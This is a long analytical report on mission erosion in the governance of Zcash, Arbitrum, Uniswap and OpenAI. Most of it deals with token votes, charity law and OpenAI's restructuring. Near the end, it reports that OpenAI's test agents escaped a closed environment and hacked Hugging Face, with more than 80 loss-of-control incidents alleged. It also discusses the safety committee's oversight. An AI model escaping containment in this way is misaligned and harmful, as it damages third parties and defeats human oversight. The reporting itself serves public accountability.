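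Swihart left on 4 January, and most of the others followed two days later. The Block's *Zcash developers quit, form new company after board clash* (2026) reported his claim that the board had constructively discharged the team, meaning it had made their jobs intolerable. The Defiant's *Zcash Team Exits* quoted his phrase "malicious governance actions". He also accused the four directors of being out of line with Zcash's mission, according to Particle.news' *Entire ECC Team Resigns Over Bootstrap Rift, Forms CashZ, Unveils New Wallet*. The board insisted that the mission was unchanged and that the dispute was about legal duties. Brigner was the only employee left. ZEC fell by as much as 20% in 24 hours, according to Jaupi's *Zcash Plunges 20% After Entire Core Team Exits Amid Dispute*.

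### The settlement

Both sides had reasons to settle. Bootstrap still owned Zashi's name and other intellectual property but had almost nobody to maintain the wallet. The developers had the skill to maintain it and the right to reuse its open code. Particle.news reported that they had already announced a new wallet based on Zashi and promised to move users to it within weeks.

They reached an agreement in February or early March. Bootstrap announced on the Zcash forum that it had authorised the transfer of Zashi and its intellectual property, and that ECC would wind down. The four directors kept their seats. Bootstrap gave up its role as one of the keyholders for the reserve of development coins and agreed to transfer the z.cash website to the Zcash Foundation. Neither side's announcement gave a price, so outsiders could not judge whether the charity had received a fair one. A participant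 in the dispute confirmed only that the wallet's intellectual property "has been sold".

Charity law was only a partial safeguard. It let the board refuse the original terms, and possibly get better ones, but it could not make anyone work for the charity. The wallet ended up with the company the departing team had formed, which was the main purpose of the original proposal.

### What happened to the mission

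The new company, Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), raised more than $25 million from Paradigm, a16z crypto, Coinbase Ventures and others, according to The Defiant's *Zcash Dev Team's New Company Raises $25M in Seed Round*. This was about 17 times the price first offered to the charity. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the investors were buying shares in a team and its future work as well as a wallet, but they suggest that the first offer would have left Bootstrap with little of the value its company had created.

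Zcash itself came through well. ZODL renamed the wallet Zodl, and ZecHub's *Wallets*, a community directory, still lists it as open source. The network kept running, and other groups kept working on it. In November 2026 the Zcash Foundation announced fixes for ten security problems in its node software, in *Zebra 7.1.0*. Another developer, the Swiss nonprofit Shielded Labs, is funded by donations and gives donors no ownership or vote, according to its *Transparency Statement*.

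The 2020 plan to keep ECC's team under a charity failed. This was not quite erosion as defined here, because ECC did not depend on venture capital before its staff left. ZODL, however, answers to investors. Its wallet is now in the position where Dmitrenko found the most licence changes and other restrictions, though his sample covered different kinds of software. The directors feared that a for-profit owner would close the wallet, but this has not happened so far.

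ZODL's funding also changed the argument over the 20% share. On 30 October 2026 Swihart proposed ending it two years early, which would finally give miners everything Wilcox had promised them. Daodu (2026), in *Zcash Developers Want to End a $300 Million Dev Fund Early*, put the two development reserves at more than $300 million, with ZEC at $1,281. After two halvings the share had fallen to 360 ZEC a day, but at that price it was worth about $460,000. A company with $25 million from investors could probably manage without the share more easily than developers who relied on grants. Maxime Desalle had proposed ending only the 8% for community grants and saving those coins for later mining rewards. In November Wilcox co-wrote a third proposal, to redirect the 8% to a legal defence fund, according to Basis Desk's *Zcash Draft ZIP Diverts Grants to Legal Defense Fund* (2026), an AI-generated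 news report.

As long as the current rule lasts, ZODL's investors can also vote on grants. One of them is Cypherpunk Technologies, which announced a $5 million investment in ZODL in *Cypherpunk Makes $5M Investment into Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL)*. In its replies to staff, Bootstrap's board put the firm's holdings at about 290,000 ZEC. At the minimum turnout of 420,000 ZEC, Cypherpunk could approve a grant to ZODL even if everyone else voted against it. But turnout can be much higher. ZecHub's *Zcash Shielded News* reported 1.49 million ZEC for a 2025 vote on the grants programme, and the same holding would have been about a fifth of that.

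## Arbitrum and Uniswap: principles left to token votes

Zcash's coin holders vote on how to spend one fund, but token holders at Arbitrum and Uniswap have formal power over much more. They can spend the treasury, set some fees and decide whether a foundation gets money. Arbitrum is a network that makes Ethereum transactions faster and cheaper, and Uniswap is an exchange that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains. In 2023 Arbitrum's holders voted down their own foundation's first proposal. In 2025 Uniswap's holders approved a plan that raised the token's value and wound down their foundation.

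### How token voting works

Each token gives one vote, so anyone can buy more votes. Holders who don't want to study every proposal can delegate their votes and keep the tokens. Delegates include research firms, other crypto projects and people known only by a pseudonym. Many holders neither vote nor delegate.

Some votes are only recorded polls, and somebody must then carry out the decision. In an on-chain vote, a program on the blockchain does this automatically. Groups that govern themselves this way call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), after the type of fund that lost its ether in 2016.

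Arbitrum's first vote shows how much a few participants can matter. Arbitrum DAO's *AIP-1* records about 131 million votes, or 1.3% of the ten billion ARB tokens. This percentage overstates holders' apathy, because most of the supply was still locked or in treasuries. Votes were also concentrated. In the forum thread *AIP-1*, the group Plutus described itself as the third-largest delegate, with more than 13.5 million votes. That was equal to about a tenth of all votes cast, and not far short of the 16.4 million cast in favour.

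The two larger delegates must each have had at least as many votes as Plutus, so the top three had at least 40.5 million. A majority of the votes for and against was about 58.4 million, so if the three had agreed, they would have needed at most about 18 million more to decide the result. Holders can take their votes back from a delegate who uses them badly, but only if they are paying attention.

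### Why founders issued voting tokens

"Exit to community" means passing ownership or control of a company to its users instead of selling it or listing its shares. In *Why to DAO*, Merk (2024) studied how Uniswap, the Optimism network and their investor a16z publicly explained such moves. All three said that spreading control would make the technology more robust. a16z advised start-ups to keep control until they had a successful product, then hand it over in stages. It also said US regulators were less likely to treat a token as a security if no single party controlled the project.

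The founders and investors also had money at stake. Uniswap Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced an $11 million investment round led by a16z about a month before it issued the UNI token in September 2020. It allocated 40% of the tokens to its team, investors and advisers. Merk found that the company's public account barely mentioned this allocation. Competition probably affected the timing of the token, because a fork called SushiSwap had just copied Uniswap's design, added a token and drawn away much of the exchange's capital.

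Owners give something up in an ordinary exit, but Merk found no discussion of founders or investors losing existing rights. Merk described the handover as incomplete because it added token holders on top of the old owners. The study covers three organisations' public statements, so it cannot establish private motives or how common they are. But the allocations alone gave insiders a large potential vote. They were allocated 40 per cent of the one billion UNI issued, or 400 million, more than three times the number that later decided Uniswap's most important proposal.

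### Arbitrum asks for approval after the fact

When Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum, announced the ARB token in March 2023, its co-founder Steven Goldfeder told Fortune (2023) that the token was "a tool to decentralize" and not a cash grab. The launch documents assigned 4.278 billion ARB to a treasury that token holders controlled.

Voting on the first proposal, AIP-1, opened on 27 March. It combined the DAO's rules, the structure and first directors of a new Cayman Islands foundation, and $3.5 million in set-up costs. It also gave the Arbitrum Foundation 750 million ARB, then worth nearly $1 billion, for grants and running costs. One delegate pointed out in *AIP-1* that this left the treasury with only 3.527 billion ARB.

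Before voting on AIP-1 ended, the Arbitrum Foundation disclosed that it already had the tokens and had sold some of them. It said the proposal was meant to ratify earlier decisions and was not a request. Token holders asked what would happen if they voted no. One wrote that the DAO "now looks powerless".

The Foundation apologised for its communication but defended its actions. It argued that a DAO cannot choose its own first voting rules, because nobody can vote until somebody has set them. It also said that Arbitrum needed an organisation with money and discretion because some companies would negotiate only in private. It added that its 7.5% of the token supply was less than comparable foundations had received, and that token holders could remove its directors.

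The point about voting rules is correct, but it does not explain why the Foundation needed $1 billion in tokens before the first vote. It could have started with a small budget and asked for more, as several delegates suggested. The comparison with other foundations bears on the size of the allocation, but not on whether holders should have approved it first. The Foundation also conceded that its launch documents had included its own share under "DAO treasury".

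Some of the opposition was mild. TreasureDAO, a gaming project with delegated votes, rejected AIP-1 but thought the Foundation had acted in good faith and needed a large fund. It warned that token holders tend to underestimate what technical work costs. It mainly demanded more detail and a separate vote on each question.

As the vote headed for defeat, the Foundation promised to split up the package, hold a separate vote on the 750 million tokens and not use its own tokens in votes, according to CoinDesk's *Arbitrum Foundation Pledges New Votes, No 'Near-Term' ARB Sales Amid Community Revolt* (2023). Two more votes that month decided what happened to the money.

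| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIP-1: approve the whole package | 16.4 million | 100.3 million | 14.1 million | Failed |
| AIP-1.05: return 700 million ARB to the treasury | 21 million | 118 million | 2 million | Failed |
| AIP-1.1: lock up the 700 million and set a budget | 137.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.4 million | Passed |

The Foundation had already transferred the other 50 million. blockworksres.eth's *AIP-1.1* would unlock the remaining 700 million evenly over four years and let holders change the schedule. The Foundation accepted a first-year operating budget of $36 million and promised regular reports. A companion proposal, AIP-1.2, cut the tokens needed to make a proposal from five million to one million, according to CoinGape.

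Holders therefore rejected the Foundation's procedure but let it keep the money. Some of the delegates who had objected to AIP-1 also opposed returning the tokens, including Blockworks Research, whose account put the compromise to a vote. The Block's *Arbitrum proposal to return 700 million ARB fails by overwhelming majority* (2023) suggested that large delegates cared about the Foundation's ability to fund the network, and that the lockup already dealt with the problem. Some smaller holders thought the Foundation had taken the tokens and then negotiated over how to spend them.

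The token vote was only a partial safeguard. It came too late to stop the first transfers, but it forced the Foundation to accept limits on 93% of the money. Insiders may also have been unable to protect the Foundation by voting. A participant in the forum discussion on Arbitrum Foundation's *Proposal* noted that the network's "service provider" could not vote its own tokens until they vested a year later.

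The first on-chain version of the lockup mistakenly counted the four years from 23 March instead of 17 April, which would have unlocked about 12 million ARB too early. Arbitrum DAO's *[UPDATED] AIP-1.1* (2023) explains that the proposers noticed the error after voting had opened and submitted a correction. Automatic execution stops officials from ignoring a vote, but voters have to check that the code matches the text they are approving.

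Holders then used their powers regularly. By November 2024 they had held more than 280 polls and 40 on-chain votes and allocated over 400 million ARB, according to a talk listed by Devcon, an Ethereum conference. The DAO therefore controlled real money, but these totals don't show how often it refused a request from the Foundation or Offchain Labs.

### Uniswap and the fee switch

On Uniswap, people called liquidity providers deposit pairs of tokens in a shared pool, and traders swap one token for the other at a price set by a formula, so no staff are needed to match buyers with sellers. In the second version, traders pay a 0.3% fee on each trade, all of which originally went to the providers. Nobody can alter the programs that run the pools or stop anyone from using them. Labs can filter its own website, and one forum participant recalled that it had censored the site for fear of regulators,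 but traders could still reach the programs in other ways.

Many users therefore regarded Uniswap as a public good, like an open internet standard. But its programs also contained a "fee switch", which let UNI holders divert part of the providers' income. Using it would not break any written promise. The dispute was over whether a neutral exchange should make money for people who merely owned its token.

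The Defiant's *Uniswap Passes 'UNIfication' Fee Switch Proposal* describes "years of back and forth" over fees. Token holders wanted income from the exchange, while others feared that liquidity providers would move to a cheaper rival. Paying holders also carried a legal risk, because a token that shares in a business's income looks more like company stock. In May 2024 the Uniswap Foundation postponed a vote on fees after a stakeholder raised a new concern.

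Labs, meanwhile, began charging a fee in October 2023 on many trades made through its website and wallet. The fee, which had reached 0.25% by 2025, went to the company and its shareholders rather than to UNI holders. Traders could avoid it by using another website, so the exchange itself stayed neutral, but the fee gave the company and the token holders competing claims on the same business.

### The 2025 proposal

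In November 2025 the founder of Uniswap and two leaders of the Foundation proposed to end this conflict. In *UNIfication Proposal* (Adams, Ng and Walsh, 2025), they asked holders to turn on the fee switch and use the income to destroy, or "burn", UNI. A program holds the fees and releases them only to someone who burns a set amount of UNI. As the supply shrinks, each remaining token should become more valuable.

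For a $10,000 trade in the second version of Uniswap through Labs' website, the changes would work as follows.

| Who receives the fee | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity providers | $30 | $25 |
| Uniswap Labs | $25 | $0 |
| UNI burning | $0 | $5 |
| Total cost to the trader | $55 | $30 |

Holders would also burn 100 million UNI from the treasury, roughly the amount that might have been burned if fees had been used for this since 2020. Labs would drop its own fees and receive 20 million UNI a year to develop the exchange. Most of the Foundation's staff would move to Labs, and Adams would join the Foundation's board.

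Supporters, who had waited years for this, argued that a token with no link to the exchange's success gave nobody a reason to look after the exchange. They welcomed Labs' decision to give up its separate income. Traders who used Labs' website would also pay less.

Several critics worried about the liquidity providers. The proposers hoped to compensate them with a new kind of auction, which they estimated could raise providers' returns by $0.06 to $0.26 per $10,000 traded. That is far less than the $5 providers would lose in the example above, though lower costs for traders might bring providers more business. One participant observed that Labs was a venture-backed company whose investors expected its shares to gain value. The same person thought burning tokens would turn Uniswap from a public good into a commercial product, but still liked the plan's direction.

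*UNIfication Proposal* replied that fixed programs would keep Uniswap open to everyone whatever the holders decided. This is true of access, and in the second version the code also limits the diverted share to a sixth of the trading fee. That limit protects providers more reliably than the vote does, because holders cannot vote to raise it.

The proposal passed on 25 December with more than 125 million UNI in favour and 742 UNI against, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025). The 742 UNI were worth about $4,400. UNI's price had risen by 18.9% in a week. Liquidity providers were the ones giving up income, but they had no vote unless they also owned UNI.

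### What happened in 2026

Holders had created the Uniswap Foundation by a vote in 2022, after its organisers asked for $74 million to pay for grants and operations. It did not wind down for lack of money. Its *Summary FY’2025 Financials* reports $49.9 million in cash and stablecoins at the end of 2025, and another $85.8 million in tokens. Most of its staff moved to Labs, and a small team stayed to distribute grants. The foundation does not plan to ask holders for more money, and the proposers said it would close once it had spent its remaining funds.

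Labs then took over most of an independent nonprofit's work, including future grants. A services agreement forbids it to pursue strategies that conflict with token holders' interests, but liquidity providers and traders have no comparable protection. The Block (2025) reported that the agreement is legally binding under a Wyoming law for decentralised nonprofit associations. Enforcement of the agreement is untested.

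The fees have continued to spread. In July 2026 Adams proposed extending them to the exchange's fourth version and several more networks, according to NewsBTC's *Uniswap Founder Proposes v4 Protocol Fees Across Multiple Networks* (2026). During the expansion, fees became stuck on a network called X Layer, and in November Labs asked holders to approve a repair, according to EconoTimes' *Uniswap Snapshot Vote Targets X Layer Route After a Stalled Fee Burn* (2026).

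Large institutions are also buying UNI. *BlackRock offers DeFi trading for the first time, buys Uniswap tokens* (Roberts, 2026) reported that BlackRock, the world's biggest asset manager, had bought UNI while bringing one of its products to the exchange. Each token carries a vote, though there is no sign that BlackRock has used its tokens to influence a decision.

### Does the revenue pay for the commons?

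The best defence of the fee is that somebody has to pay for shared software. Mozilla relies on Google's money and the Ethereum Foundation relies on a finite endowment, while Uniswap can charge its traders. A project with its own income is less exposed to a sponsor's demands, and the fee takes only a small part of each trade.

Under Uniswap's plan, fees fund development only indirectly. The fees go toward destroying UNI tokens, and the money for development comes from the treasury. If burning raises UNI's price, the 20 million tokens that Labs receives each year will pay for more work. But the initial burn destroyed as many tokens as Labs would receive in five years, worth about $590 million at market prices. The proposers answered that the treasury had held about 370 million UNI and was not short of resources, and that holders could redirect the fees later. Holders who mainly wanted to fund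 the commons could have sent the fees to the treasury from the start, as one forum participant suggested.

The plan also ties the development budget to UNI's price. On the day the vote ended, 20 million UNI was worth about $118 million. Labs now has a strong interest in keeping that price high, whereas the Ethereum Foundation's board has told its staff not to promote short-term price rises.

Arbitrum's token holders defended the principle effectively, and doing so also protected their investment. The Foundation had taken tokens that it might sell, and Blockworks' *Arbitrum Walks Back $1B Proposal* reported that ARB fell 18% over the weekend of the dispute. At Uniswap, leaving all the trading fees to liquidity providers would have cost holders potential income, and almost nobody voted for it. Ether holders' refusal to release the coins frozen in 2017 looks more principled, but it also kept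 those coins off the market. Holders can use a token vote to punish officials who bypass them, but such votes are unlikely to protect a principle that lowers the token's price.

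## OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI was founded on the idea that the people in control should have no financial stake in the result, unlike token holders at Arbitrum and Uniswap, who can profit from the decisions they vote on. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started it in December 2015 as a charity to research artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Under its legal articles it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and donors funded its early work. Since October 2025, its business has belonged to a company with ordinary shareholders, in which the charity initially held about a quarter of the shares.

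### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a set of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made similar statements (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*), so the general aim does little to distinguish OpenAI from its competitors.

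The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, a promise that could end its own business. OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage of development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was close enough and careful enough.

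This promise remains untested, though the occasion to act on it may no longer be far off. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, noted that Altman expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The coalition found that the promise was still on OpenAI's website but saw little sign of how the company now regards it.

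### The profit cap

Training large AI models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote. OpenAI warned them in writing that it might be wise to treat their money as a donation. It also kept the governance of AGI with the charity, and Microsoft's later rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

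The subsidiary capped what investors could earn. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their original stake, and any profit above that went to the charity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If someone invested $10 million and the profits due on that stake came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive $500 million.

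The cap still let investors become very rich from an ordinary success. It would limit their returns only if AGI made OpenAI so profitable that a few shareholders would otherwise hold enormous wealth, the outcome the founders said they wanted to prevent. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors but never published the full details.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave the public no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the announcement.

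Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Other investors pressed for his return. The dismissal also put many employees' money at risk, because they expected to sell their stakes in a planned deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

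The directors' stated complaint was about candour, so it is not clear that they were defending the mission. They also explained themselves badly, and a better-prepared board might have kept more support. But the episode tested the board's control over the company, and that control failed in five days. Investors did not have to outvote the directors, because the employees could leave for a funder that was ready to employ them, and the charity would have been left in control of a company with almost no staff. Bootstrap's directors faced a similar threat at Zcash two years later and kept their seats, but they lost the team and then the wallet.

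### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI still needed far more capital, and new investors wanted ordinary shares. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would keep a minority stake and fund projects in health care, education and science. The following spring the Japanese investor SoftBank disclosed that a planned $40 billion investment could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Few organisations in the earlier cases stood to lose such a specific sum by keeping a commitment.

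The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have gone to court to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general oversees charities incorporated there, as OpenAI is, and California's oversees charities that operate or hold assets in the state. Former employees, nonprofit groups and Musk urged them to act.

On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control and confirmed that it would remove the profit cap. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one organisation seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. His argument is only half convincing, because if competition keeps profits down, few investors will reach a 100-fold return and the cap would cost them little. Investors had reason to want it removed mainly because they thought an extreme success was still possible.

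OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
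| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The charity | Not mentioned | The charity has no special right |
| The charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | In force | Not mentioned | Kept with the rest of the Charter |

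The officials' power to object was enough to stop the attempt to end nonprofit control, but in the final deal they let OpenAI drop the profit cap and limit the mission's priority to one class of decisions.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI made its commitments in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, and Delaware's attorney general issued a statement with closely matching terms. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions, three of which matter most for safety.

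The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It holds this power through a special class of shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell most of the business or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

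The third concession requires the company to give the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the Foundation's directors, a right of approval over actions that affect safety and security. The committee can demand precautions or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

The agreement also gives the attorney general regular meetings with the company's senior staff and 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of mission or control. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's consent. These terms are stronger than the mission safeguards in most of the earlier cases, such as the Ethereum Foundation, whose board can replace its Mandate without anyone else's approval.

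There are still several ways around them. The Foundation's powers last only as long as it holds the special shares, which its own board may decide to give up. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy of the contract that sets out the committee's approval right but has not published it, so the public cannot tell exactly what counts as a safety or security decision. The coalition Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and mission might also conflict. The company must publish the Charter as its principles, but its certificate of incorporation does not include the promise to assist a rival. In the coalition's view, the promise would have to be there to bind the company legally. The committee's approval right rests on a contract, and such rights are hard to enforce, as the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's found when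 it sued the company's owner, Unilever.

California's attorney general also had interests besides the mission. The agreement opens by citing the jobs OpenAI provides and the more than $1 billion a year it adds to the state's economy, and its first term keeps the headquarters in California. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the headquarters commitment among the concessions, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. Wanting a large employer to stay weakens an official's position when negotiating with it.

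OpenAI presents the result as a success for the mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, wrote that it kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." He argued that the Foundation would have more to spend on its charitable work as the company grew, and that changes after talks with the attorneys general had improved OpenAI. He also stressed that the Foundation had gained access to large resources before AGI arrives. This last point is strong, since the charity had little money of its own before the deal.

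### The cap and the word "safely"

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation's new holding as conventional equity, which rises and falls in value with other shareholders' stakes. At the closing, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

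Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the deal. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By year's end it had $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

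80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Not For Private Gain lawyer Tyler Whitmer, notes that the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the price was fair. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the charity is probably much better off than it was with about 2% and a claim on profits above the cap. If OpenAI is extremely successful, the charity is worse off. In the example above, a 500-fold return would have sent four-fifths of the profits on that investor's stake to the charity. Now the charity's share stays near a quarter, plus whatever the extra shares bring, however large the profits become. Not For Private Gain adds that the extra shares reward fast growth, which could make the Foundation's directors less willing to delay a model.

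OpenAI's decision to drop its cap on investor returns fits this report's definition of erosion. OpenAI had published the cap, came to depend on investors who disliked it, and removed it to raise more money from them.

OpenAI also changed its stated mission. Its earlier tax returns described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The OpenAI Foundation now says its mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or freedom from financial pressure. OpenAI explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, replied that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it.

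Ebrahim's objection is especially strong because the agreement requires directors to judge safety questions by the mission alone, and the mission no longer mentions safety. The directors could answer that AGI cannot benefit everyone unless it is safe, and that the Charter still lists long-term safety among its principles. A court would probably accept that reading, but a director who wanted to release a risky model could also argue that people would benefit from having it sooner.

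### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars before leaving its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and others in federal court, claiming that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves. By then he owned a competing AI company, so winning would also have helped him commercially.

The suit went to trial in 2026 and failed in May because Musk had brought it too late. The time limit for suing runs from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the harm. OpenAI argued that Musk had known of its commercial plans for much longer than the limit allowed. He had taken part in discussions about a for-profit company in 2017, and OpenAI had publicly announced its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019. The court accepted that the claims were too late, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission.

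Time limits on lawsuits make gradual erosion harder to stop. A donor who sues at the first small change may have little harm to prove, but one who waits until the change is unmistakable may find that the time limit began running years earlier. In California, the attorney general generally has ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, which is another reason enforcement depends so heavily on public officials.

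The trial forced OpenAI's directors to describe their oversight under oath, and much of what outsiders know about the safety committee comes from that testimony.

### The committee's first year

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had also held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee has real influence, since a delay can lose a company its lead over rivals. But the dates and reasons are not public, so one or both delays may have come before the 2025 agreement. Management also complied, so the committee's veto has not been tested against a company that wants to refuse.

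The committee may have trouble using its powers because it has little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. The company must supply whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, so a shortage would suggest that the Foundation has not asked for enough or that the company has not provided it. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", which is odd because the Foundation can halt the company's releases. The 80,000 Hours interview similarly concluded that the committee has strong powers but may lack the will to use them.

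The two boards are also nearly identical. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives who joined in July 2026, serve on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The agreement required a second Foundation-only director within a year. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked there.

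*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, judged that this met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on the company's board, so if the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors, most of those voting would be deciding about themselves and their colleagues. Christiano's appointment still mattered, because he knows the technical risks and has no duty to the company's shareholders.

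The same review also reported that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally owned shares in Cerebras. OpenAI's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

#### Two safety policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the California law SB 53 and a European code of practice. SB 53 lets the state seek penalties if a developer breaks its own published framework, which gave OpenAI a reason to promise less.

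Not For Private Gain found OpenAI's newer safety policy weaker than its older one. Under the older policy, OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of capability in certain dangerous fields, and would work with outsiders to test its safeguards. Under the newer one, OpenAI makes no commitment to stop and says only that it "may" seek outside input. The older policy also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one applies largely to those it releases.

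Any company's lawyers would advise keeping legally enforceable promises narrow, and OpenAI has not withdrawn the older policy. In August 2026 it paused some training and testing when a model called Astra approached the critical level for cyberattacks. But the older policy had required OpenAI to work out safeguards before a model reached that level, and OpenAI was still updating the policy when it classed Astra as critical. OpenAI only partly kept that commitment, and its stricter promises are now the ones it can break with the least legal risk.

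#### The July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had missed or misjudged earlier warning signs. The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, which would not have helped because the models were still in testing. But the committee also has authority over development, and could have demanded stricter precautions if it had known of the danger.

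OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. If nobody did, the committee lacked information it needed to guard the mission. If it knew and let the tests continue, more staff and better reports would not have been enough. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to decide safety questions by the mission alone, but without information about how the decisions were made.

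OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It published technical reports and tightened its testing environments. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Outside assessors could give the committee information that does not pass through management first, though the company chose to admit them and could presumably choose not to invite them back.

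### State inquiries, the missing report and the listing

Attorneys general have also used laws other than charity law. In June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot's users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that the coalition included 42 attorneys general and was also looking at data practices and child protection. By November at least eight states were suing over harm to users.

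After the Hugging Face incident, the two state offices that had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring began investigating the company. California served a subpoena on 30 September. Delaware's justice department served one a year after approving the new structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of putting growth ahead of safety.

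Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. In the 2025 agreement, the company had promised his office timely information about its operations. If the allegation is true, the regular meetings have not given the state the insight into OpenAI that they were meant to provide.

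OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

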